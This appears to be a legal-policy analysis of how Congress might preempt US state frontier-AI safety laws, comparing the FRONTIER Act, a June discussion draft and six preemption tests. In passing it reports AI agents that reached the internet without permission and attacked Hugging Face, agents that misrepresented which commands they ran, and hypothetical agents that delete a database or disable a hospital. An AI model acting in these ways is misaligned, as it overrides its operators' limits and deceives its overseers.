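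Laboratory safety is a closer comparison. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, requires permits for DNA research. A California rule on isolating test machines would similarly govern how a local business handles a hazard, without determining which models residents of other states may use.

In an essay quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki compare AI safeguards to the roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made cars safer. That comparison supports shared federal and state authority. In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for new cars, while states write most traffic laws and state law governs most lawsuits after crashes.

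The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that in September Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately. It also says he is proud to have opposed three federal attempts to block state AI laws. OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web.

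### A deleted database and a missed warning

If Congress reserved "loss of control" to the federal government, a broader definition would take more ordinary business law away from the states. Suppose a furniture company in Ohio tells a coding agent to delete some old test records and leave its customer database alone, but the agent deletes the database. The agent has disobeyed an instruction, broken a rule and gone beyond its intended scope, each of which makes this a loss-of-control scenario under the Risk Evaluation Act's definition.

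The definition's breadth does little harm in that bill. The Department of Energy would mainly use the definition to decide what to look for when it tests advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part in the testing before releasing a model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill has no preemption clause, so the furniture company could still sue under Ohio law.

If Congress copied the same seven items into a clause barring state regulation, Ohio might be unable to require businesses to keep backups or to have a person approve large deletions. The clause might even block the company's lawsuit. Limiting the clause to frontier models would not solve the problem, because many coding agents run on those models.

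A narrow definition creates the opposite problem by excluding early warnings. Under the state laws, most types of incident are reportable only if they cause an injury or worse. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned what happened because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

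Only one reporting category in the state laws requires no actual harm, and it concerns deception. Arnold and Llerena think the exemption for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking ability and had not planned for an attack on a real company. They consider the requirement of a materially higher catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the July attack was far from causing mass casualties.

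The outside investigation did not settle whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. Greenblatt reports that in more than 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These trials were easy to notice, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A developer would have trouble deciding whether such behavior was deception before a reporting deadline of 72 hours or even 15 days. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law has the order backwards, since officials need the report to find out whether there was deception.

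The FRONTIER Act avoids the injury requirement, but it leaves its key term undefined, so developers could still dispute whether they had lost control. When an agent first reached the internet on 26 May, OpenAI could have argued that it had not lost control because it could still end the training run. A better trigger for reporting would be an event that engineers can check, such as an agent entering a network that its developer had closed to it. That rule would have required a report more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

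The definition of loss of control can vary with its purpose. Arnold and Llerena suggest using broad categories where reporting takes little effort and narrower ones for more burdensome disclosures. By the same reasoning, preemption should have the narrowest definition because it takes away a state's power to act. An agent's unauthorized internet access could trigger a short report to both state and federal officials. The federal government would take exclusive command only when a system had escaped its developer's control, threatened severe harm and required coordinated action across state or national borders. The Ohio database would remain a matter for the furniture company, its software supplier and the state's courts.

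## How have bills in Congress drawn the line?

Congress's first serious attempt to override state AI law would have blocked almost every state law written for AI, so it did not need to define loss of control. The moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, including laws already in force. It would have blocked rules on subjects as different as hiring software and biological weapons, and put almost nothing in their place.

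Generally applicable laws would have stayed in force. A state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot for fraud under its ordinary fraud statute, but it could not have required the chatbot's developer to guard against fraud.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the campaign for the moratorium, which became a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's names and likenesses. She soon abandoned that deal and helped lead the effort to remove the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

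### What Congress would give in return

After that defeat, people who wanted preemption began to offer something in exchange. Dean Ball, who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed that Congress name the categories of state law it would displace, such as rules on algorithmic pricing and algorithmic discrimination. In return, federal law would require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they manage severe risks. Naming the categories makes it easy to see what states would lose. But the two sides of the trade concern different subjects, so a job applicant who lost the protection of a state discrimination rule would gain nothing from a developer's published safety plan.

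The legislative framework that the White House published on 20 March 2026 was vaguer about what states could regulate. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that it paired preemption with protections for children and consumers but opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. Congress would override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and keep states out of "areas better suited to the Federal Government". States would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning power over data centers and control of their own use of AI.

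It is unclear from those phrases whether California's SB 53 would remain in force. The law costs a large developer little, so its burden may not be "undue", but the administration could still argue that catastrophic risk is better suited to federal control.

Blackburn returned to the subject the same month with a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to Lennett, it combined preemption with protections for children, intellectual property and conservative speech. Those protections addressed the complaint that the moratorium had offered nothing in return, but they also tied preemption to several other disputes, any of which could defeat the bill.

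### The June draft

The Great American AI Act was the first of these proposals to have a sponsor from each party. Bullock says that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and that Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026.

The discussion draft's federal duties covered a defined set of security risks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a definition of catastrophic risk much like the one in state law. The largest developers would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check it every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

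The preemption clause was much wider than those duties. For three years it would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, whatever harm the law addressed. "Development" meant what a developer does to a model before deployment, including:

- deciding what to train the model to do
- training it, fine-tuning it or otherwise substantially changing its weights
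- testing it and deciding whether it is ready for deployment.

The draft therefore divided federal and state power by stage in a model's life, as Frazier had proposed. It would have left rules on how companies train chatbots to respond to suicidal users to the federal government, along with rules on pathogens. Hendrix reports that states would have kept their generally applicable laws and their authority over what happens at or after deployment.

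DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Bullock expected it to reach much further, almost certainly displacing California's AB 2013, the replacement for Colorado's AI Act, and a Texas law that bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

### Why courts might look at a law's effect

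No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so the number of state laws displaced would have depended on how courts read "specifically". Bullock places the phrase between two that courts already know. The broader one, "relating to", can displace any state law with a connection to the subject. The narrower one comes from the federal law on spam email, which displaces only a state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, so a judge can usually decide by reading the state law's text.

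Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice, whatever the legislature called it. He relies mainly on *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). After an undercover video showed workers abusing cattle that could not walk, California barred slaughterhouses from buying or butchering animals in that condition and banned the sale of their meat. Federal law allowed slaughterhouses to hold such pigs for inspection and sometimes process them. It also barred states from adding requirements on slaughterhouse operations.

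California argued that its sales ban regulated sales, which the federal clause did not mention. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If the label were enough, a state could impose any rule it liked on a slaughterhouse by banning the sale of meat produced in another way. (The later California pork law survived in *Ross*, but the producers in that case did not rely on a federal preemption clause.)

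The same reasoning could apply to a state law that forbids companies to operate a chatbot that encourages self-harm. On its face, the law regulates operation, which the June draft left to the states. It would probably be valid if operators could comply by filtering the chatbot's replies, but probably invalid if they could comply only by retraining the model, because it would then in effect regulate development. Bullock lists Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act among the laws whose validity was uncertain for this reason. An invalid law could also become valid later if engineers found better filters.

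Some commentators read the draft as displacing only the three frontier laws and others like them. Bullock concedes that *National Meat* and similar cases concerned broader federal wording. The Court in *National Meat* also accepted that a state might ban the slaughter of horses, so judging state laws by their effects does not displace every law that affects a regulated business. Even so, Bullock's prediction is safer, because if judges looked only at a law's wording, any state could have avoided the clause by writing "operator" instead of "developer".

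Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the draft. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. According to Hendrix, two technology trade groups supported the draft, while critics of its preemption included the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue."

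### What the FRONTIER Act reserves

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter House bill that draws a different line between federal and state authority. The 74-page bill drops the draft's provisions on education and the workforce. Section 9 bars state rules on what a developer discloses about how it manages catastrophic risks, on outside audits of that work, and on the developer's reports to government about safety or security incidents.

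Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this matches preemption to the functions the act performs. The approach is close to the trade Bullock had called a reasonable compromise.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk repeats most of the wording in the state laws but adds help with a "cyber weapon". A developer would therefore have to plan for human-directed hacking, which state law largely omits, if an attack could reach the casualty or damage threshold. The bill does not define "cyber weapon", so companies could still argue about which hacking tools count.

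The bill uses "national security" as a ground for redacting documents, restricting what auditors may copy, and delaying a public report on a model that a company has deployed confidentially. It does not use the phrase to determine which state laws it would block, and neither did the moratorium or the June draft.

### Where the bar and the federal duties differ

The powers states would lose closely but imperfectly match the duties the federal act would impose. The incident reporting clause is the widest of the three because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier model or the harm could be catastrophic. If a state required companion chatbot companies to tell its health department when an adult user attempts suicide after a conversation, Section 9 might bar that requirement, even though the federal act would require no such report.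 The savings clause would protect the state law only where it concerned minors. A court might read the incident reporting clause more narrowly because its heading refers to "frontier AI", but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding the words "catastrophic risk".

Another gap arises because state law and the federal bill define a large company differently. A developer that earned $600 million a year and had trained a frontier model, but had spent only $800 million on AI development over three years, would count as large under state law. It would therefore have to publish a safety framework. The federal bill requires a framework only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion. If Section 9 displaced the state duty, neither government would require this company to publish one.

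Commerce could widen this second gap but not close it. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the act.

Section 5 contains a second preemption provision, which has attracted much less attention. The richest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. State laws contain no comparable test. If a catastrophe followed, the IVO would be immune from suit under federal and state law. The only exception would be a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.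 A hospital that lost its computers after a careless assessment could not recover anything from the IVO.

However, Section 9 does not expressly bar some stricter kinds of state law. A ban on releasing models above a certain danger level, or a requirement that a company encrypt its model weights, would fall outside the section's three listed subjects of disclosure, audits and reporting. New York could in theory revive its abandoned ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal scheme, and they might win, but they could not rely on Section 9's list.

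The savings clause also depends on who counts as a developer. The bill's definition includes companies that build or train a model for their own use and excludes only those that are "solely" deployers. A hospital that retrains a model on its own records might be both a developer and a deployer. The bill would preserve state rules on how the hospital uses the model with patients, but it might preempt a state duty to report the model's security failures.

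Lawsuits raise a similar problem. California's case against OpenAI relies on unfair business practice and public nuisance laws, which do not target AI developers and are protected by the savings clause. But the bar also covers a state "order". If a California judge ordered OpenAI to hire an outside safety auditor, the company could argue that the order targeted an AI developer even though the laws behind it did not.

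### Does "new" spare existing state laws?

Section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. The bill does not define "new" or set a date after which an obligation counts as new, so courts could read the word in two ways.

In the first reading, an obligation is new if a state creates it after the federal act becomes law. SB 53 would then survive because California has enforced it since January 2026. This reading uses the ordinary meaning of "new". It also gives the word an effect, since Congress could bar all state obligations by leaving it out.

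Under the second reading, an obligation is new if it adds to what federal law requires, no matter how old the state law is. The word "enforce" gives this reading some support, since states already enforce existing laws. The sponsors' stated aims also give it some support. Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote that the clause targets the three frontier laws. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. A clause that left all three state laws in place would hardly achieve that.

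The text does not settle the question, though California would have the better argument. The Supreme Court starts from the plain wording of an express preemption clause, and a summary from one sponsor's office is weak evidence of what the other members voted for. Still, developers and states could not be sure of the outcome until a court ruled.

Even if California won, Section 9 would freeze its law. The state could not shorten its 15-day deadline for incident reports or add an audit, and the 47 states without frontier laws could not copy SB 53. It is less clear whether Illinois could keep its audit duty, which its legislature approved in 2026 but companies must first meet in 2028. A federal law passed in 2027 would come after the vote but before the first audit. New York could face a similar dispute when its new office writes detailed rules under an older statute. Congress could prevent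 most of these disputes by setting a cutoff date or listing the state laws it wants to displace.

### When the bar would start and end

The FRONTIER Act's bar on state law has no expiry date. The June draft's bar would have expired after three years, as would its federal transparency and audit duties. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two. Keith reports that Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision in the "Frontier AI Act", and Crowell & Moring says Obernolte introduced the bill in June. Fiefia's complaint that three years is too long would apply even more strongly to the actual bill, which would bind the states until Congress changed it.

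Section 9 has no delayed start either, so states would lose their power on the day the act became law, before most of the federal duties began.

| Federal duty | When it would start |
|---|---|
| Public report with each new frontier model | At once |
| Incident reports | When Commerce sets up a reporting system, within 180 days |
| Safety framework, annual compliance audit and registration | After one year |
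| IVO assessments for the richest developers | One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO able to do the work |

If courts decided that the act displaced existing state laws, California's safety framework requirement would end on the act's first day, and no federal duty would replace it for a year. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws until their replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

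Commerce might also struggle to meet its deadlines. The FRONTIER Act requires three sets of regulations within 180 days, but unlike the June draft, it authorizes no new money beyond the fees that pay for the registry. Congress could fund the work separately, but until it did, states would be giving up their rules while the federal office might lack the staff to write its own.

State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement, but the U.S. attorney general could halt a state's case at any time by suing over the same violations. The state could resume its case only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal judgment could leave the state with nothing to pursue.

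### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce use a five-step procedure to suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company used only internally. No state official has this power under the frontier laws.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is present or impending.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary states in writing why there is no time.
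3. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
4. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
5. The Secretary may then issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making new findings.

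An order would also cover modified copies of the model and, unless it stated otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. A willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

This would be much fairer than the Fable 5 order. The Secretary would have to explain the danger, state what would end the order, inform Congress within three days and publish any final order. But the official who issued the order would also decide the hearing or choose who conducts it. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The Fable controls lasted 18 days, so a similar episode could begin and end before any judge examined the evidence.

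A federal court in Washington, D.C., would review final orders and could overturn one only if the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress this autumn. Under the draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington before halting a model, and could do so only over a near-term risk of mass harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The draft would override some state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making orders against it harder to obtain, but its version would also stop an official from withdrawing a product on weak evidence. Going to a judge takes time, although courts can issue temporary orders within hours.

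Section 8 would also bar every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to use export controls as the administration did in June, but officials could still use them by giving another reason, such as the theft of American technology. They would have good grounds to do so if the suspected harm was serious but well below the catastrophic threshold.

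These limits do not apply to the states. Neither Section 8 nor the three subjects in Section 9 expressly prevents a state from ordering a company to shut down a model, and the Secretary gains no power to order a company to keep one running. The best argument for excluding states was the risk of such conflicts between federal and state orders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing conflicting orders would have to persuade a court that the state's order obstructed federal policy. The bill would displace state disclosure rules, which cause little trouble in an emergency, but leave judges to resolve conflicts over orders, which are the most dangerous kind.

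### The November outline

Trahan's new section-by-section summary of 19 November turns the bar into "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day one, but a state could require reports within 24 hours.

This would largely end the dispute over "new", because the strength of a state law would matter more than its age. It would also reverse the purpose of the July clause, since any provisions of the three frontier laws that go beyond the federal rules would survive. Trahan has not released the full text, which might specify who decides whether a state law is more protective.

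According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The federal government would therefore take on more work, even though the bill would displace less state law.

### Prospects after the midterms

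LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July bill was referred to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and that neither has voted on it. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress is very unlikely to pass it before it lapses in January.

The new Congress will be more likely to support a federal floor. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. House Democrats could pass Trahan's new version without Obernolte. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 56 Democrats, at least four Republicans would have to vote for it. President Trump could then veto the bill, and neither majority is large enough to override him without Republican votes.

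Trump would have reason to refuse, because his framework asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" standard and a floor would let California and New York go further. The technology industry would also have less reason to lobby for the bill. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that what matters is whether companies get "a harmonized national approach". His association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

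Democrats also disagree among themselves about how far to go. Crowell & Moring lists several rival plans for the new Congress:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists.
- Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain catastrophic incidents.
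- Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a federal process for testing and verifying models.

The incoming House also includes Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator. He supports federal safety rules with independently verified standards. If Trahan reintroduces her bill, he will be able to vote on whether SB 53 stays in force.

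## Which way of defining the boundary works on hard cases?

Judges will have to apply whatever boundary Congress draws to state laws it did not foresee. The bills so far have used different tests. The FRONTIER Act combines the type of risk with the kind of duty, while the June draft used the stage of a model's life. Most tests seem sensible when applied to a published plan for preventing biological weapons, but they lead to very different results for a rule on water utilities or a lawsuit against a hospital.

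### Six tests and five state measures

A statute could use any of six tests or combine several. The wording below is illustrative and does not come from any bill. Each sentence begins "No State may enforce a requirement that".

- **Type of risk:** "... addresses the risk that an AI model will help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack, or escape human control."
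- **Severity:** "... addresses the risk that an AI model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident."
- **Stage:** "... governs what a developer does to an AI model before deployment, including training, modifying and testing it."
- **Size:** "... binds a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years."
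- **Regulatory function:** "... makes an AI developer disclose how it manages a model's risks, undergo an outside audit, or report incidents to a government."
- **Purpose:** "... a State adopted in order to protect national security."

The six tests use the word "requirement" broadly, so they can displace lawsuits as well as regulations. The word has the same broad sense in the federal statute on medical devices, which Bullock cites. That statute bars state requirements that differ from the federal ones, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this wording also blocked a damages suit by a patient whose catheter had burst during a heart procedure.

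Now suppose that one state has these five measures, all of them invented:

1. **Weapons-risk plan.** The largest AI developers must publish a plan for preventing their models from helping anyone build a weapon of mass destruction.
2. **Utility cutoff.** Electricity and water companies must keep a manual switch that disconnects AI agents from pumps, valves and circuit breakers.
3. **Child-safety law.** A chatbot may not encourage a minor to self-harm. Filters miss too many of these conversations, so companies can comply only by retraining their models.
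4. **DNA screening.** Companies that sell synthetic DNA in the state must check orders for dangerous sequences, including sequences that an AI model has altered to look harmless.
5. **Hospital suit.** An AI agent that a hospital uses to maintain its computers disables them. Forty patients die or suffer serious injuries, and the hospital and its suppliers lose $900 million in data and equipment. The patients sue the hospital and the agent's developer under ordinary negligence law.

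Comparing the tests requires some view of which answers are right. The standard used here is that a measure is federal if it governs how a developer manages a weapons, cyberattack or loss-of-control risk in a model that serves the whole country. Everything else stays with the states. This is close to the division that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia supports. Under this standard, only the weapons-risk plan is federal. Whether a stricter state plan could survive alongside the federal one is a separate question.

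DNA screening is the most debatable of the five, because it also needs a national minimum. But the FRONTIER Act, for example, contains no screening duty, so a similar AI statute that displaced state screening laws would leave nothing in their place.

| Test | Weapons-risk plan | Utility cutoff | Child-safety law | DNA screening | Hospital suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard for comparison* | *Federal* | *State* | *State* | *State* | *State* |
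| Type of risk | Federal | Federal | State | Federal | Federal |
| Severity | Unclear | Unclear | State | Unclear | State |
| Stage | Federal | State | Federal | State | Depends on the claim |
| Size | Federal | State | Depends on the company | State | Depends on the defendant |
| Regulatory function | Federal | State | State | State | State |
| Purpose | Unclear | Unclear | State | Unclear | State |

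### Why the tests disagree

Sorting by type of risk produces the most outright errors, because a list of risks does not specify who must address them. The utility's switch guards against an agent that escapes human control, and the DNA company's checks guard against a biological weapon. Both measures would become federal, although neither requires an AI developer to do anything. Limiting the test to requirements on AI developers would return both measures to the state, along with the patients' claim against the hospital, but their claim against the developer would still be federal.

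Some incidents also involve more than one type of risk. If a chatbot told a 15-year-old how to make nerve gas, a state could treat this as a failure of child protection or as a weapons risk. Fiefia's HB 286 could have covered it as both. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill's child protection plan applied to chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, and the same conversation could also fall under its public safety plan. A statute that divides authority by risk therefore needs a rule for overlaps.

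Only the stage test clearly takes the child-safety law away from the state. Courts would probably look at what a company has to do to comply, as Bullock expected for the June draft, and retraining a model is development. Frazier's model statute softens this result by letting a state law survive if its influence on a model's design is trivial ("de minimis") and its main effect is on use within the state. A law that makes a company retrain its chatbot for every user in the country probably wouldn't qualify.

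Even the meaning of "development" is uncertain. Frazier generally treats fine-tuning for a specific local purpose as use, while the June draft counted fine-tuning before deployment as development. An Ohio hospital that adapted a model to its own patient records would be subject to Ohio's rules under Frazier's definition, but might be exempt from them under the draft's. The draft, as Bullock quotes it, also covered only what a developer does "prior to" deployment. Companies retrain chatbots that people are already using, so a judge would have to decide whether each update was a new model or a change to an old one.

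The White House framework of March 2026 would create a similar problem for the child-safety law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans Press National AI Framework to Preempt States* reports that the framework would bar states from regulating AI development but let them enforce generally applicable child-protection laws. A law written only for chatbots is not generally applicable, so the exception might not cover it.

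Leaving child safety to the states makes compliance harder for companies. On the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. Even a well-drafted national security carve-out would not resolve that conflict.

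The hospital suit comes out differently because the patients have two claims: that the hospital gave the agent access to systems it did not need, and that the developer trained the agent carelessly. Under the stage test, state law still governs the claim against the hospital but not the claim about training. Under the size test, the result for the developer depends on how much money it has spent. Patients could recover damages from a small company but not from OpenAI, even if both had made the same mistake.

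The White House framework would add another distinction by stopping states from penalizing developers for third parties' unlawful conduct involving their models, Biometric Update reports. Assuming that "penalize" includes damages, the developer might have this defence if a hacker had taken over the hospital's agent, but not if the agent had acted on its own, because no third party would be involved.

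Size is a poor test in other ways too. Read literally, the illustrative sentence would exempt a large AI company from a state's minimum wage. It would also not cover a ten-person firm that downloaded a powerful model, removed its safeguards and published the result, even though this could endanger the public as much as if a large company had released it. Size can help decide who can afford an audit, but it does not identify which subjects are national.

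Under a purpose test, a law's validity can depend on its preamble. Suppose Ohio and Michigan require the same cutoff switch for utilities, but Ohio's legislature cites faulty software and Michigan's cites Chinese hackers. Ohio's law would stand and Michigan's would be invalid. Legislators would quickly learn to leave out national security reasons. The Supreme Court's split over Virginia's uranium ban suggests that judges would disagree about whether to look for unstated reasons.

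Bullock comes close to a purpose test himself when he suggests that Congress could displace state laws "intended to encourage the safe development of frontier AI systems" if it adopted federal safety policies. He offers this as an example of proportionate preemption, not as statutory text. It would cause problems as statutory text because a child-safety law that requires retraining is arguably also meant to make frontier models safer.

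Defining the boundary by regulatory function gives the expected answer in all five cases, partly because only one of the measures requires disclosure, auditing or reporting. On its own, the test would also displace a state law requiring an AI developer to publish the results of tests for racial bias in hiring, even though such a law has nothing to do with national security. Congress would need to combine the test with a list of risks.

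### Applying a harm threshold in advance

A severity test compares a state law with a number of casualties, but most safety laws apply before there are any. Suppose the state had also told hospitals to limit what AI agents can reach by 1 January, and the agent disabled the hospital in June. In December, the hospital's engineers might have made these estimates for the coming year:

| Possible outcome | Chance | Deaths and serious injuries | Property damage |
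|---|---|---|---|
| No serious failure | 90% | 0 | $0 |
| The agent disables this hospital | 9% | 40 | $900 million |
| The failure spreads to other hospitals | 1% | 200 | $3 billion |

A judge could apply the threshold to these figures in at least three ways.

- **What could happen.** The worst outcome passes both limits, so the rule is federal.
- **What will probably happen.** The chance of passing either limit is only 1%, so the rule belongs to the state.
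- **The average outcome.** The expected number of casualties is 0.09 × 40 + 0.01 × 200, or 5.6. The expected damage is 0.09 × $900 million + 0.01 × $3 billion, or $111 million. Both are far below the limits, so the rule belongs to the state.

The FRONTIER Act's definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of passing the threshold, but the bill does not specify how likely an event must be to count as material. If a 1% chance is enough, the rule on hospital agents is federal, and if a one-in-a-million chance is enough, so is almost any rule on AI in a hospital or power station.

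When the agent fails in June, the incident causes 40 casualties and $900 million in damage. It falls outside the threshold, which requires more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Coming close to both limits doesn't count. Nobody could have used this result in December to determine which government had authority over the safeguard. The engineers would have faced the same risk then even if the failure had later spread to other hospitals.

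Judging severity after the event creates a different problem. If doctors later find that 11 more patients suffered serious injuries, a lawsuit that began under state law could lose its legal basis before trial.

The FRONTIER Act already contains one sharp cutoff of this kind. It gives IVOs, the licensed bodies that assess the richest developers, near-total immunity for losses from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If an incident caused 40 casualties and $900 million in damage, the most natural reading is that no catastrophic risk had materialized, so injured patients could sue a careless IVO under state law. If it caused 51 casualties, they could sue only for willful misconduct, so victims would have weaker rights after a worse incident. In the first case, an IVO might argue that the risk had materialized even though the harm fell short of the threshold, and a court would have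 to decide.

A threshold causes less trouble when it only defines what a company must plan for. A developer that is unsure whether an accident would injure 40 people or 60 can include it in its safety framework with little extra work. But if the same threshold determines whether a state law is valid, a legislature has to predict how many people an accident would injure before it knows whether it may pass a law to prevent it.

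### Open-ended terms and closed lists

Congress could avoid these details by barring state requirements on "AI risks to national security" and leaving the term undefined. Officials could then respond to a new danger without waiting for an amendment. But someone could connect almost any AI law to national security through a long enough chain of reasoning.

Frazier argues that slowing American developers would weaken the country's defences. That reasoning could make all five measures federal. The weapons plan and DNA screening concern weapons, and the utility cutoff concerns the power grid. The child-safety law would take engineers' time and the hospital suit would take a developer's money, so both could slow development. Frazier does not propose an undefined security test, but a lawyer for an AI company could use his argument without his limits.

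Trade law shows how broadly "national security" can be interpreted. A 1962 statute lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security and requires him to consider the economic health of individual industries. In September 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on kitchen cabinets and upholstered furniture. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive on security, so a state would struggle to prove that its chatbot law posed no threat.

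A closed list of risks is more predictable, but it becomes outdated. Bullock's history of electricity gives an example. When homes began to use electric power in the 1880s, generators had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current later let companies send power over long distances, and states became the main regulators from 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on electricity sold across state lines, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left local retail sales to the states. A legislator dividing these powers in 1890 could hardly have listed interstate wholesale sales, because that market did not yet exist.

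Lists of AI risks are becoming outdated faster. California's 2025 definition of catastrophic risk left out help with cyber weapons. The FRONTIER Act included it in July 2026, and four months later Trahan's outline reportedly added duties on AI systems that help build their successors. Even a numerical definition can become outdated. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review the Act's computing threshold at least every two years and account for more efficient training methods, but the department could not lower the threshold in response.

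The closed list is still the better choice because its mistakes are easier to repair. If Congress leaves a risk off the list, states can regulate it until Congress acts, whereas an open-ended term that covers too much takes away states' authority over subjects that no federal rule covers. Bullock would also limit the damage by letting preemption expire after about two years. Writing in November 2025, he notes that the public did not yet have ChatGPT three years earlier.

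Congress could make the list easier to update by letting the Commerce Department propose additions and take public comments. An addition should displace state law only when a federal duty on the same risk takes effect. Otherwise the department could displace state rules just by adding a risk to the list.

### The combination that misplaces fewest cases

The best combination pairs a closed list of risks with a short list of regulatory functions, and applies only to developers that already have a matching federal duty. For example, a statute could say, "No State may require an AI developer to disclose, submit to an audit of, or report on its handling of a listed risk while federal law imposes the same kind of duty on that developer." The listed risks would be those in the type-of-risk test.

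This clause resembles Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act but differs in two ways. The last condition replaces a separate size test, so state law would still apply to companies too small for the federal duty, and to large companies until their federal duty began. The clause also has no casualty threshold. It makes the weapons-risk plan federal once a matching federal duty exists and leaves the other four measures to the state.

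However, four of the five measures belong to the state under the standard used here, so any narrow clause would do well on them. A harder test is a state rule that lets only licensed security professionals use AI models to write attack code. The case for federal control of such access rules is strong, but the clause would leave them to the states because they do not require disclosure, auditing or reporting. The clause would also let a state order a model offline when federal officials wanted it running.

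A second sentence could deal with both: "No State may order a developer to restrict access to a frontier model, or to suspend it, because of a listed risk if a federal official has the power to do so." Without the word "developer," the sentence might also invalidate the utility cutoff, since disconnecting an agent from a water pump restricts access to a model.

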